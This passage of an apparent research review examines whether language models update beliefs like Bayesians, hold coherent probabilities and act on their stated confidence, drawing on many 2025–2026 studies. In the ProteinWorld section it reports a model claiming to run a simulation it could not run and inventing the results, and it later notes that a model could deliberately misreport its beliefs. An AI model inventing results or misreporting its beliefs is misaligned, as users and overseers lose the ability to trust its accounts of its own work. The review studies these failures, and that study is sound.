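### What reasoning and code add

Filbry and colleagues compared models directly with an ideal Bayesian. In one task, a model played 20 Questions, asking yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. The researchers checked whether its probabilities for the animals matched those implied by Bayes' rule, given the model's own estimates of how likely each answer would be for each animal.

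In the other task, ProteinWorld, the model has to identify an invented protein by choosing experiments. The prompt contains the starting probabilities and the distribution of results for each protein, so every step has a correct answer.

None of the five models tested without reasoning updated accurately in either task. By the end, the models gave the right animal or protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than the ideal Bayesian did. The stronger models often identified the most likely protein but gave it the wrong probability.

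For example, after one measurement, Gemma 4 31B gave a probability of 0.643 to a protein called Xylocorein and 0.357 to one called Nebulase. The measurement had a probability density of about 0.354 under Xylocorein and 0.012 under Nebulase, and it practically ruled out the other two proteins. All four were equally likely beforehand, so the correct probability for Xylocorein was 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or about 0.967. With reasoning on, Gemma calculated the densities one by one and got 0.967.

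A model can also meet one standard without meeting the other. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B satisfied transitivity in at least 96% of cases in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test, but it updated its probabilities badly on a single measurement.

All three models that Filbry and colleagues tested with reasoning came close to the correct probabilities in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian throughout. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers that hit the length limit. Reasoning helped less in 20 Questions, where the models aren't given the probabilities. Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

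A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the answer, so one has to estimate it by simulation. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro two experimental results and compared its answers under three conditions:

| Protein | Correct answer | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 37.2% | 10.2% | 54.6% |
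| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 21.4% | 0.8% | 45.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 14.8% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 26.6% | 84.7% | 0% |

With reasoning alone, the model correctly chose simulation as the method, but it described running one when it had no way to do so and made up the results. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and gave two of the proteins a probability of zero. This is a serious mistake because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability, so no evidence can raise it above zero. When the model could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came within about 1.5 percentage points of every correct probability.

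These results are strong, but ProteinWorld largely tests calculation, much like a choice between gambles with stated odds. A scientist usually has to judge how likely a result would be under each hypothesis, and a model that judges this poorly could apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Could a language model ever be fully coherent?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that incoherence is built into language models because they pick a likely next word instead of averaging over the possibilities, as a rational forecaster who is unsure of the odds would.

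Suppose A and B can't both happen, and a model gives some weight to each of three views about how likely they are:

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| View 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| View 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. If the model always gives the most likely answer, it will answer 30% for A and 40% for B, as in View 1. But for "A or B" it will answer 30%, because Views 2 and 3 both give that number and have a combined weight of 0.6.

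A bookmaker can then sell the model a $100 bet on A for $30 and a $100 bet on B for $40, and buy a $100 bet on "A or B" from it for $30. The payouts cancel, so the model loses $40 whatever happens. The weighted averages, 21%, 25% and 46%, would have been coherent. Sampling an answer instead of taking the most likely one is worse, because the model may then give different probabilities for the same question.

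Goldstein constructs cyclic preferences in the same way, from a mixture of rankings that are each transitive.

The argument assumes that the model is unsure which number to give, and that its probabilities for answers to different questions all come from one consistent set of views. GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit this description well. It gave the same answer every time to 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, so it was rarely choosing between likely numbers. If those fixed answers had come from one consistent set of views, they would have been almost perfectly coherent. The answers were incoherent probably because the model worked out each one separately.

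Goldstein accepts that a model may be coherent within one conversation, because it can take its earlier answers into account. This fits the findings of Filbry and colleagues and of Andrews and Sarkar. He suggests that each conversation might then count as a separate agent, even if the underlying model does not count as one.

A model could also calculate the weighted average and give that as its answer. Goldstein replies that training discourages a model from being so certain of one number, because people give many different numbers in the text it learned from. This is not very convincing for a model that reasons first, because once it has written out a calculation that ends in 21%, "21%" is by far the most likely continuation.

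Dragonevskiy offers a better explanation of why coherence fails across conversations. Suppose half of all writers assert a claim and half deny it, but 60% of formal writers assert it and 40% of casual writers do. A perfect predictor of text will give the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after a casual one. Someone can then buy a bet on the claim at 0.4, sell the same bet at 0.6, and keep 0.2 whether or not the claim is true.

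The predictor mistakenly uses the style of the question as evidence about the answer. More data wouldn't help, because its predictions of the text are already accurate. The mistake comes from what developers train the model to do, so they can try to correct it with further training.

Dragonevskiy trained small models to be more coherent by penalising them whenever a simulated bettor could profit from their answers. The profit from inconsistent answers about a claim and its negation fell about a hundredfold. Half the runs ended with uninformative answers, but adding a calibration term to the training objective prevented this. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, near-perfect coherence came with near-total confidence on most questions, so part of the improvement may have been overconfidence. It therefore seems too strong to say that language models can never have coherent probabilities,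 though predicting text does not by itself give a model one coherent set.

### Training a model to update

A more direct approach is to train a model on examples of good updating. Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a flight-recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model suggests one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model must infer how much the user cares about each.

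According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models that haven't been trained to reason this way often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

Qiu and colleagues trained one version of each model on the flights that users wanted. They trained another on the recommendations of a Bayesian program, which starts without knowing the user's preferences and updates after every round. The program's recommendations are sometimes wrong, especially early on.

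Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) later examined these models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The version of Gemma 2 9B trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time on new cases. The version trained on the correct flights agreed 69% of the time, and the original model did little better than the one in three expected by chance.

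This comparison favours the first version, because it measures agreement with the program that trained it. But the program's imperfect recommendations might still make better training examples than the correct answers. In the first round, nobody can tell which flight a user wants, so the correct answer is partly a matter of luck. The program's recommendation shows what the evidence supports at that point.

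The first version's mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last choice. For the version trained on correct answers, the figures were 48% and 26%. Neither version was sensitive to the order in which the user's choices appeared, though language models often are.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models can apply what they learn this way to new domains. Tsvilodub and colleagues found estimates of the user's preferences in the internal activations of both trained versions. The estimates in the version that had learned from the Bayesian program were closer to the program's own.

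## Do a model's choices follow from its stated beliefs?

A model could pass separate tests of its preferences and its probabilities and still act against its own forecasts. For example, it might give rain a probability of 90% and then bet $10 at even odds against rain. The standard of subjective expected utility connects preferences and probabilities by requiring that a single set of probabilities and a single utility function together explain all of an agent's choices.

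### What Savage added

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem recovers only an agent's utilities from its choices, while Savage's also recovers the probabilities the agent assigns to events. If an agent would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it stays dry, it must think rain is more likely. If the agent is indifferent between winning $100 if it rains and a 70% chance of winning $100, it gives rain a probability of 70%.

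This inference assumes that money is worth the same to the agent whether or not it rains. An ice-cream seller who loses business on wet days might prefer the bet on rain as insurance, even if rain is unlikely.

Savage's axioms also cover more choices than a researcher can ask about, so Andrews recommends a condition that Echenique and Saito published in 2015 for finite lists of purchases.

### The Echenique–Saito test

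Suppose a rain ticket pays $5 if it rains on Saturday, and a dry ticket pays $5 if it doesn't. An agent spends $60 on tickets twice, with no news about the weather in between:

| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | $2 | $1 | 25 | 10 |
| Second purchase | $1 | $1 | 20 | 40 |

These purchases satisfy GARP, a test of preference. The agent could have afforded the first basket at the second prices, but the second basket would have cost $80 at the first prices, more than it had. If the agent also gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain 40%, its probabilities are coherent, so it passes a test of belief too.

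But if the agent is risk-averse or risk-neutral, no single belief about the weather explains both purchases. In the first, it could have swapped one rain ticket for two dry ones. It would have less money in dry weather than in rain, so an extra dollar is worth at least as much to it in dry weather. It should therefore refuse the swap only if it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as no rain, which means a probability of rain of at least 2/3. In the second purchase, the tickets cost the same and the agent bought more dry ones, so its probability of rain must be at most 1/2.

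Echenique and Saito's condition extends this reasoning to any number of states and purchases. The test pairs larger payouts with smaller ones, so that each state and each purchase appears as often among the larger payouts as among the smaller. For each pair, the price of the ticket with the larger payout is divided by the price of the other, and the results are multiplied together. The agent's beliefs cancel out, and the product must never exceed 1. Here it is 2/1 × 1/1 = 2, so these purchases fail. Purchases satisfy the condition if and only if some set of probabilities and some increasing, concave utility function could have produced them.

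Andrews also proposes measuring how badly an agent fails by leaving out comparisons between nearly equal payouts. In the example, the conflict disappears only when the test leaves out comparisons between payouts that differ by a factor of two or less, which gives a score of 0.5 out of 1.

Andrews knew of no such test on a language model as of August 2026. A failure would also need careful interpretation. It could come from ambiguity aversion, which Tak and colleagues found in most of the models they tested, or from circumstances like the ice-cream seller's. Economists have weaker tests that allow for each of these.

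### Diagnoses that reveal more than the stated probability

Another way to test whether a model's choices follow from its stated beliefs is to ask it for both a probability and a decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, did this with four medical tasks: diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They asked for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether the model would diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

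They proved that if a stated probability is the model's real belief, two things must follow. First, once the stated probability is known, the model's decision must provide no further information about whether the patient has the condition. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease and diagnoses 40 of them with it. If those 40 turn out to have the disease more often than the other 60, the model's decisions reflect information that the 30% estimate doesn't include. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that are better when the patient has the condition.

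If either condition fails, no near-rational agent could hold the stated beliefs and make the same decisions. "Near-rational" here includes agents that choose somewhat randomly, as in a random utility model. The researcher doesn't need to know how the agent weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm, but the proof assumes the agent weighs them the same way for every patient. So a model that was more cautious with older patients could fail even if its stated probabilities were sincere.

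Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, but by different amounts. Adding Llama's decisions to its stated probabilities reduced the error in predicting the true condition by 15% on average, compared with 5% to 6% for the others. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the decisions about diabetes didn't improve the prediction, although the statistical test still detected a violation.

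The second condition held more often. Choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations and in the wrong direction in one, Llama on fever. In the other six, choices may not have shifted between some levels of probability.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's overall probability for a condition equalled the average of its probabilities for different kinds of patient, weighted by how common it thought each kind was. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one, which is possible because an agent can act faithfully on incoherent probabilities.

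Meeting both conditions would show only that some near-rational agent with the stated beliefs could have behaved the same way. The model could still be deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

### Sensible decisions based on bad estimates

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts to write short Python programs. A model could decline a contract at no cost, or accept it and earn $1 if its program worked but lose $1 if it didn't. Before deciding, it estimated its chance of success. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts and could see its earlier results.

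The researchers chose the tasks so that a model would succeed at half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that perfectly predicted its own success would earn $0.50 per contract.

Every model was overconfident, and their average estimates of their chance of success were still above 50% by the ninth contract. But their decisions mostly followed from these estimates, because each model accepted contracts when its estimate was above some threshold and declined them otherwise. If a model estimates an 80% chance of success, its expected profit based on that estimate is $0.60, so accepting is reasonable even if its true chance is 50% and it will make nothing on average.

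These models roughly maximised expected utility given their own estimates, but those estimates were poorly calibrated, and some models also seem to have learned too little from evidence. GPT-4.1's estimates and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose mostly because it accepted fewer contracts. Its estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it didn't get better at telling which tasks it could do.

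Barkan and colleagues used the thresholds to work out von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions. A model that accepts only when its estimate is above 75% must be indifferent at 75%, so

0.75 × u(+$1) + 0.25 × u(−$1) = u($0).

If u($0) = 0 and u(+$1) = 1, then u(−$1) = −3, so losing a dollar matters three times as much as winning one. All the models came out as risk-averse, and their utility increased with profit. The increase is weak evidence of rationality, because any threshold between 0% and 100% produces an increasing function. A model that accepted every contract would also follow a threshold perfectly.

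The prompt's instructions were to maximise profit, which calls for a threshold of 50%, but also to decline any contract the model wasn't confident about. The models' apparent risk aversion may partly result from the second instruction. It also helped them, because a higher threshold can offset some of the error when a model's estimates are too high.

When Barkan and colleagues gave models longer programming tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every step, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along. Reasoning models did no better than non-reasoning models.

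### Raising the cost of a mistake

If a model really acts on its beliefs, it should also become more careful when mistakes cost more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by letting models answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining earned nothing. A model with confidence c should answer only if

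c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

At a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50%, and at a penalty of 10 it is about 91%.

The models barely changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. On a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, but its decisions matched the rule only 26% of the time. Applying the rule to its stated confidence would have raised its score, scaled by the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

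This doesn't necessarily contradict the contract experiment, where the penalty always equalled the reward. Wang and colleagues also found that decisions mostly matched stated confidence at penalties of up to 5. Barkan and colleagues' models might have kept the same thresholds if a failure had cost $10, so their experiment can't show whether the thresholds depended on the stakes.

A model that ignores the penalty isn't pursuing the goal in its prompt, but it hasn't necessarily broken an axiom, since it may rank giving an answer above earning points.

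### Where strategic play breaks down

Researchers can use games to examine more of the steps between evidence and action. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b play a repeated two-player game, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one who doesn't know a secret word.

The researchers asked models about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, and also trained simple linear predictors, called probes, to read the same facts from the models' internal activations. The probes' predictions, which the researchers call "internal beliefs", were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs in four of five tasks. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on the correct answers from many earlier games. But for most of these facts, a similar predictor trained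 on the visible game information did much worse, so the models must have done some of the inference themselves.

The internal beliefs became less accurate when a model had to combine several inferences, and less Bayesian as play went on. Sobotka and colleagues used the same measure as Imran and colleagues, the correlation between how beliefs changed and how they should have changed under Bayes' rule. For internal beliefs, it fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the repeated game and by the third turn of the other two games. Llama at first changed its beliefs by about the right amount, but later changed them too little. Stated beliefs started out less Bayesian than internal ones and also got worse.

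The models then made poor use of their beliefs. In about 95% of the repeated games, the model would have earned more if it had chosen the action with the highest expected payoff given its internal beliefs. Its stated beliefs would also have supported better play. Part of the problem was a bias towards the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the better action, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better.

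The main experiments required an immediate answer, so they show little about models that can calculate payoffs before answering. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, showed almost no gap between its stated beliefs and its actions in games with two actions, but the gap reappeared in games with three.

### Are the stated probabilities the model's beliefs?

These results could mean that a model reports its actual beliefs but sometimes acts on them badly, or that the probability it states is just text and something else determines its choices.

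Choices about one kind of bet can't show whether a model acts on its stated beliefs. Suppose a model gives itself an 80% chance of success and declines a contract that pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure. It might believe the 80% and be very risk-averse, with the disutility of losing $1 more than four times the utility of gaining $1. Or it might be risk-neutral and act on an unstated belief of 45%. To separate belief from utility, a researcher has to vary the payoffs and see whether one belief explains all the decisions.

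Smolin and Wilder came close to doing this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers about a case predicted the other answers well. For the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90% of this predictive power.

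Smolin and Wilder also described the same stakes in different ways. They told a model to act if the probability was above 20%, told it that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or told it that acting was a bet that won four points or lost one. GPT-5.6 Terra used roughly the right threshold each time, while weaker models changed theirs with the description. These results favour treating the strongest models' stated probabilities as beliefs, at least about events in the world.

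A model's beliefs can also differ between conversations. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences in the line of reasoning they followed. This could explain some of the failures that Yamin and colleagues found, because they asked for probabilities and decisions separately. A model might act on its belief in each conversation but reach a different belief each time.

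The best evidence for the rival reading comes from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026). Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Later, they saw their answers again and decided whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

That result alone could arise if the models were using an imperfect estimate of correctness to decide. So, for the four models without reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of their stated confidence that the token probabilities of their answers could explain. The remainder still predicted the models' decisions but predicted correctness no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly measures a model's readiness to stand behind its answer. If so, the match between estimates and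 decisions in the contract experiment is weaker evidence that choices follow from beliefs, because the estimates and the decisions could both express that readiness.

Researchers could decide between the readings by offering models bets against their own answers. If a model's stated 30% is the probability it actually assigns to its answer being right, it should take an even-money bet that the answer is wrong. If the 30% only reflects reluctance to commit, there is no particular reason to expect the model to take the bet.

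Researchers can also change a model's internal state directly. Kumaran shifted Gemma 4's activations along a direction linked to stated confidence, and this changed how often the model withheld its answers. That shows that stated confidence and withholding share a cause, which could be a belief or a readiness to commit. A stronger test would repeat the intervention at several penalties for a wrong answer and check whether the stated probability and the decisions moved together as the expected utility formula predicts.

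## Do the results carry over when thinking has a cost?

The results carry over only in part. None of the axioms covers the effort of choosing, so an agent may break them by sensibly saving effort, or obey them while putting far more effort into its decisions than they are worth. Language models use more computation on harder problems, but there is little evidence that they weigh the extra computation against its benefit.

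### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that the standard theory requires calculations nobody has seen people perform in complex situations. In one of his examples, a person selling a house decides that any price above $15,000 is satisfactory and takes the first such offer. The seller may accept $16,000 when a later buyer would have paid $25,000, but offers come one at a time and the seller can't see the later ones in advance.

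A seller who knew the odds could do better. Suppose each day brings an offer of $10,000, $16,000 or $25,000, all equally likely, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. The last day's offer is worth $17,000 on average, so the day before, the seller should accept only $25,000. A day earlier, waiting is worth ⅓ × $25,000 + ⅔ × $17,000, or about $19,700. Simon derived the general rule, which is to accept an offer only if it beats what the seller expects to get by waiting. But the rule requires knowing the distribution of offers on every later day. A seller without this knowledge can start with a high price, watch what people offer and adjust.

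Looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one can take far less searching. Simon looked at two chess positions in which the next sixteen moves could go about 10²⁴ ways, and he had to examine fewer than 100 of them to find a clearly good move.

A satisficer can fail the simplest axiom test because it takes the first acceptable option it examines. If both options are acceptable, swapping their order changes its choice, which Tak and colleagues would count as a violation of completeness. Simple satisficing doesn't explain the similar-looking position bias in language models. A satisficer would sometimes take a worse portfolio because it came first, but in Buchanan and Foster's experiment, position never decided the choice when one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk.

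### Bounded optimality and resource rationality

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), asked what a designer of intelligent machines should aim for. Maximising expected utility at every instant is impossible in any interesting environment, because working out the best action takes time. A program that eventually finds the right action is possible, but such a chess program might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The agent could also work out the best amount of thinking for each decision, which the statistician I. J. Good called "type II" rationality, but that calculation takes time too and is often harder than the original problem.

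Their answer, bounded optimality, is to optimise the program instead. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine would do better in the same environment. A chess program that always looks five moves ahead will sometimes look too far and sometimes not far enough. It may still be the best program available if working out the right depth for each move would use up its time.

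This idea suits language models well, because developers train a model once and it then has to answer many kinds of questions. The best model that fits on a given computer might break an axiom on some of them.

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths formalised resource rationality in 2020 as maximising expected utility minus the cost of computation. As *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) explains, this means judging an agent by how well its method trades the quality of decisions against the cost of reaching them, and not by its actions alone. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, gives a simple version of the rule for when to stop. The value of one more step of thinking is

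E[V(after the step) − V(now)] − κ,

where V is the expected utility of stopping with the best answer found so far, and κ is the cost of the step. The agent should continue while this is positive. The rule looks only one step ahead, so it can stop too early if two steps would help but one alone would not.

### A sensible agent that fails an axiom test

Suppose three options, A, B and C, are worth 10, 9.75 and 9.5 to an agent. When it compares two of them at a glance, it picks the better one 60% of the time. Thinking raises this to 95% but subtracts 0.3 from the value the agent gets.

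Thinking therefore adds 0.35 to the chance of getting the better option. For A and C, which differ by 0.5, the expected gain is 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. For neighbouring options, the gain is half that. Both gains are less than the 0.3 cost of thinking, so the agent should not think about any of these choices.

If a researcher asks about all three pairs and the errors are independent, the agent's answers will form a cycle 24% of the time, the same rate as for any agent that follows its ranking with 60% probability on each pair. If the agent had thought each time, the rate would have been about 5%. But it would have lost 0.9 by thinking about all three pairs and gained only 0.35, leaving it 0.55 worse off.

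Thinking prevents a cycle in about 19% of triples. If a trader exploited an agent's cycles, thinking would be worthwhile if the agent lost more than 0.55/0.19, or about 2.9, per cycle. Higher stakes would also make thinking worthwhile. If the options were worth 100, 97.5 and 95, thinking would be worth at least 0.875 per choice.

This agent would pass Song and colleagues' tests of choice probabilities, because its most frequent choices still rank A above B above C. A shortcut can also produce a cycle that persists however often the choices are repeated. The academic who went by prestige when salaries were close used such a shortcut, and it might be the best rule available to someone who rarely compares job offers.

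Conversely, an agent can obey the axioms by thinking too much. If it thought about every pair until it was certain, its choices would never form a cycle, but on these three options it would lose more by thinking than it gained.

### Selten's objection

In *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, Selten (2011) described bounded rationality as a theory of "non-optimal procedures", rejecting the idea that it is optimisation with an extra constraint. He argued that people can't satisfy the usual consistency axioms because checking a body of judgements for consistency is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case as the number of judgements grows. This argument doesn't establish that consistency is always infeasible. A computer can check fifty purchases against GARP almost instantly, and an agent that always takes the larger sum of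 money is consistent without checking anything.

Selten's alternative is a better argument. *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1996) presents a model of choice that has no utility function. Suppose a firm wants both profit and market share but has no rate for trading one off against the other. It starts with a plan it can achieve and raises its target for the more urgent goal by one step. If it can't achieve that, it tries raising the other target. When it can't raise either, it stops, without checking whether another combination would be better.

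Selten and his colleagues tested the theory with people who ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods with only qualitative information about how it worked. They had several goals at once in 92% of periods, and the most successful participant earned over 94% of the maximum possible profit. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model with the same procedure built in. The model can also reject every option if none meets its minimum standards.

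The outcome for such an agent depends on its starting point, as it does for the agent with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. It will fail tests that assume complete preferences, though it may be doing well on each of its goals.

Optimising the amount of thought also leads to a regress. The agent in the worked example needs to know that its options differ by at most 0.5 before it can decide not to think about them, and finding this out might take thought. In general, an agent that has to decide how to decide faces another decision one level up, and so on without end (Lipman, 1991). Simon made the related point that an organism does not generally know the costs of its own search.

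Bounded optimality avoids the regress because a designer, or evolution, does the optimising. Selten's objection is therefore strong against resource rationality as advice to an agent in the middle of a decision, but weaker against it as a standard for outside observers, who can measure the resources a method uses and how well it performs. They still need a common scale to weigh resources against performance, and Selten denied that people usually have one.

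Philosophers also disagree about whether the resulting choices are rational. If a choice is rational whenever it comes from a rational way of deliberating, the agent in the example has done nothing wrong. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) defends evaluating deliberation and action separately, so that rational deliberation can lead to an irrational act. On that view, the agent was right not to think, but its cyclic choices are still irrational.

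### Do models change strategy to save effort?

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) claim that resource rationality emerges in language models without any reward for saving effort. Their variable attribution task is like a panel of switches connected to one lamp. Two of the switches control the lamp by a known rule, for example that it lights only when both are on. The model gets a record of several trials and has to identify the two switches.

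One strategy is to check each pair of switches in turn against the trials. Another is to go through the trials and cross off the pairs that each one rules out. Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 of these problems, with 3 to 16 switches and ten rules, to two DeepSeek models and two Qwen3 models. Another language model classified the strategies, and it agreed with human labels 86% of the time.

With three switches, the models mostly checked pair by pair. As the number of switches grew, they increasingly crossed off pairs instead. They did this less when the lamp lit only if exactly one of the two switches was on (a rule called XOR), and the Qwen models hardly did it at all. Hu and colleagues suggest that a single trial under XOR rules out too few pairs to justify the extra bookkeeping.

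The arithmetic supports only part of this explanation. Sixteen switches make 120 possible pairs. If eight switches are on and the lamp is lit, 28 pairs remain under the "both on" rule and 64 under XOR. If the lamp is dark, 92 remain under the "both on" rule and 56 under XOR, so XOR trials are not less informative overall. A more likely difference is that a lit lamp under the "both on" rule eliminates eight switches, while XOR requires keeping a long list of pairs. Having to keep that list would still be a reason to avoid the strategy.

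The claim that resource rationality has emerged goes well beyond these results. The best statistical model for predicting which strategy a language model used had a pseudo R² of 0.16, on a scale where 0 means that the predictors add nothing, so problem size and the number of trials leave most of the variation unexplained. More importantly, the language models faced no price per token and no deadline, so the experiment can't show that they balanced accuracy against the cost of thinking. A language model that optimized only for accuracy might also switch strategies if checking 120 pairs one at a time led to mistakes, and so might one that had simply learned how people write out solutions to large puzzles.

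The models also wrote more as the problems grew, but any fixed procedure takes longer when there are more pairs to check. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the length may reflect limits on how well models keep track of intermediate results. A better test would penalize each token and check whether the point at which models switch strategies changes with the size of the penalty.

### Difficulty is not the same as value

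Models do respond to difficulty. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, compared easier and harder arithmetic problems, such as sums of two numbers and sums of three. Two open models from OpenAI wrote more on the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. But a resource-rational agent should respond to how much further thought will help, so it may do best to give up on a very hard problem.

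Wang compared models and people on visual puzzles. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than successful ones. One explanation is that people give up when they stop making progress and models carry on. However, each model tried each puzzle only once, so the figure for models compares different models with each other. On a test of relational reasoning, Wang analysed people and models separately and found that successful attempts were longer for both.

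Thinking for a long time and still failing is not necessarily a mistake, since an agent has to decide whether to continue before it knows the result. Wang therefore proposes giving the same model the same problem with randomly assigned token budgets. The extra thought is useful on average if accuracy keeps rising with the budget, and wasted if accuracy levels off while the model keeps writing.

### Paying for thought that isn't needed

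Sun, Kwon and colleagues came closer to measuring waste in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (October 2026). Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. The researchers tested eight models at several settings on mathematics, science, software and computer-terminal tasks. To separate cost from success, they looked at the tasks that a model solved at every setting, and found that the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

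For GPT-5.6 Sol on software repairs, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because the model reasoned for longer and partly because it took more steps. It averaged 28 steps instead of 15 and reread a growing record at each one. Sun and colleagues conclude that the effort setting works more like a fixed multiplier than a budget that the model adapts to the task.

Hu and Wang had reached a different conclusion about OpenAI's older open models. The setting barely changed how much those models reasoned on arithmetic and seemed to act only as an upper limit. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both may be right. Neither found that the setting makes a model match its reasoning to what a task needs.

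Turning reasoning off can make a model more expensive to run. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, because it averaged 21.5 steps per task instead of 5.4. This fits the theory of resource rationality, which would predict that a little reasoning can save more than it costs.

More effort also doesn't always help. On the terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting solved five tasks that it had failed at its second-highest tested setting, but failed eight that it had solved there. Each task ran only once per setting, and when Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another benchmark, such losses were about as common as chance would produce. The evidence that models use more effort than they need is stronger than the evidence that extra effort lowers accuracy.

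Some of this spending looks wasteful only in hindsight. Someone who doesn't know whether a task is easy may sensibly pay for extra checking, and a user who selects high effort has in effect told the model that accuracy matters more than cost. But users could instead start at the lowest setting and raise it only after a check showed the answer was wrong. For most of the commercial models, this method succeeded at least as often as always using the highest setting, and it cost less. It requires a reliable way to check answers, which exists for software but not for most questions about preferences.

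Thinking can be an inefficient use of computation even when it is necessary. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) found that reasoning restored a model's ability to count letters, but required more computation as the number of letters grew. The model had to repeat this work for every question because reasoning doesn't change its weights. Since the model needs to count so often, learning to do it directly would take less computation in the long run.

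### Agents with a budget

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) imposed the costs that were missing from the switch experiment. It gave models 304 tasks with a budget and a price list. For example, a local search cost 18 units and an in-depth research tool cost 260. Some tasks needed the expensive tool, and others could be answered with a cheap search. The prices were for tools, not reasoning, but deciding whether to use a more expensive tool has the same structure as deciding whether to think longer.

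Three models used the tools directly. A task counted as a success only if the model answered correctly, stayed within budget and based its answer on evidence it had looked up. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 3.9% of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17.4% and Claude Sonnet on 24.0%.

Wu and colleagues also varied the budget. On 115 tasks that required in-depth research, the necessary steps used about 322 units. GPT-5.4 sensibly never used the research tool with a budget of 202, which was too small, but it used the tool only once with a budget of 370 and three times (2.6%) with a budget of 644. Gemini made the opposite mistake. On 72 tasks that a search using few units could solve, it chose in-depth research 1.4% of the time with a tight budget and 19.4% with a loose one. Each figure comes from one run per task, and these are not the newest models, but the errors are too large to be slight misjudgments of the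 trade-off.

Wu and colleagues' definition of a rational agent violates continuity, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They assign a utility of minus infinity to exceeding the budget, so the agent could never accept even a one-in-a-trillion chance of overspending. This matters little here because the agent knows the prices in advance.

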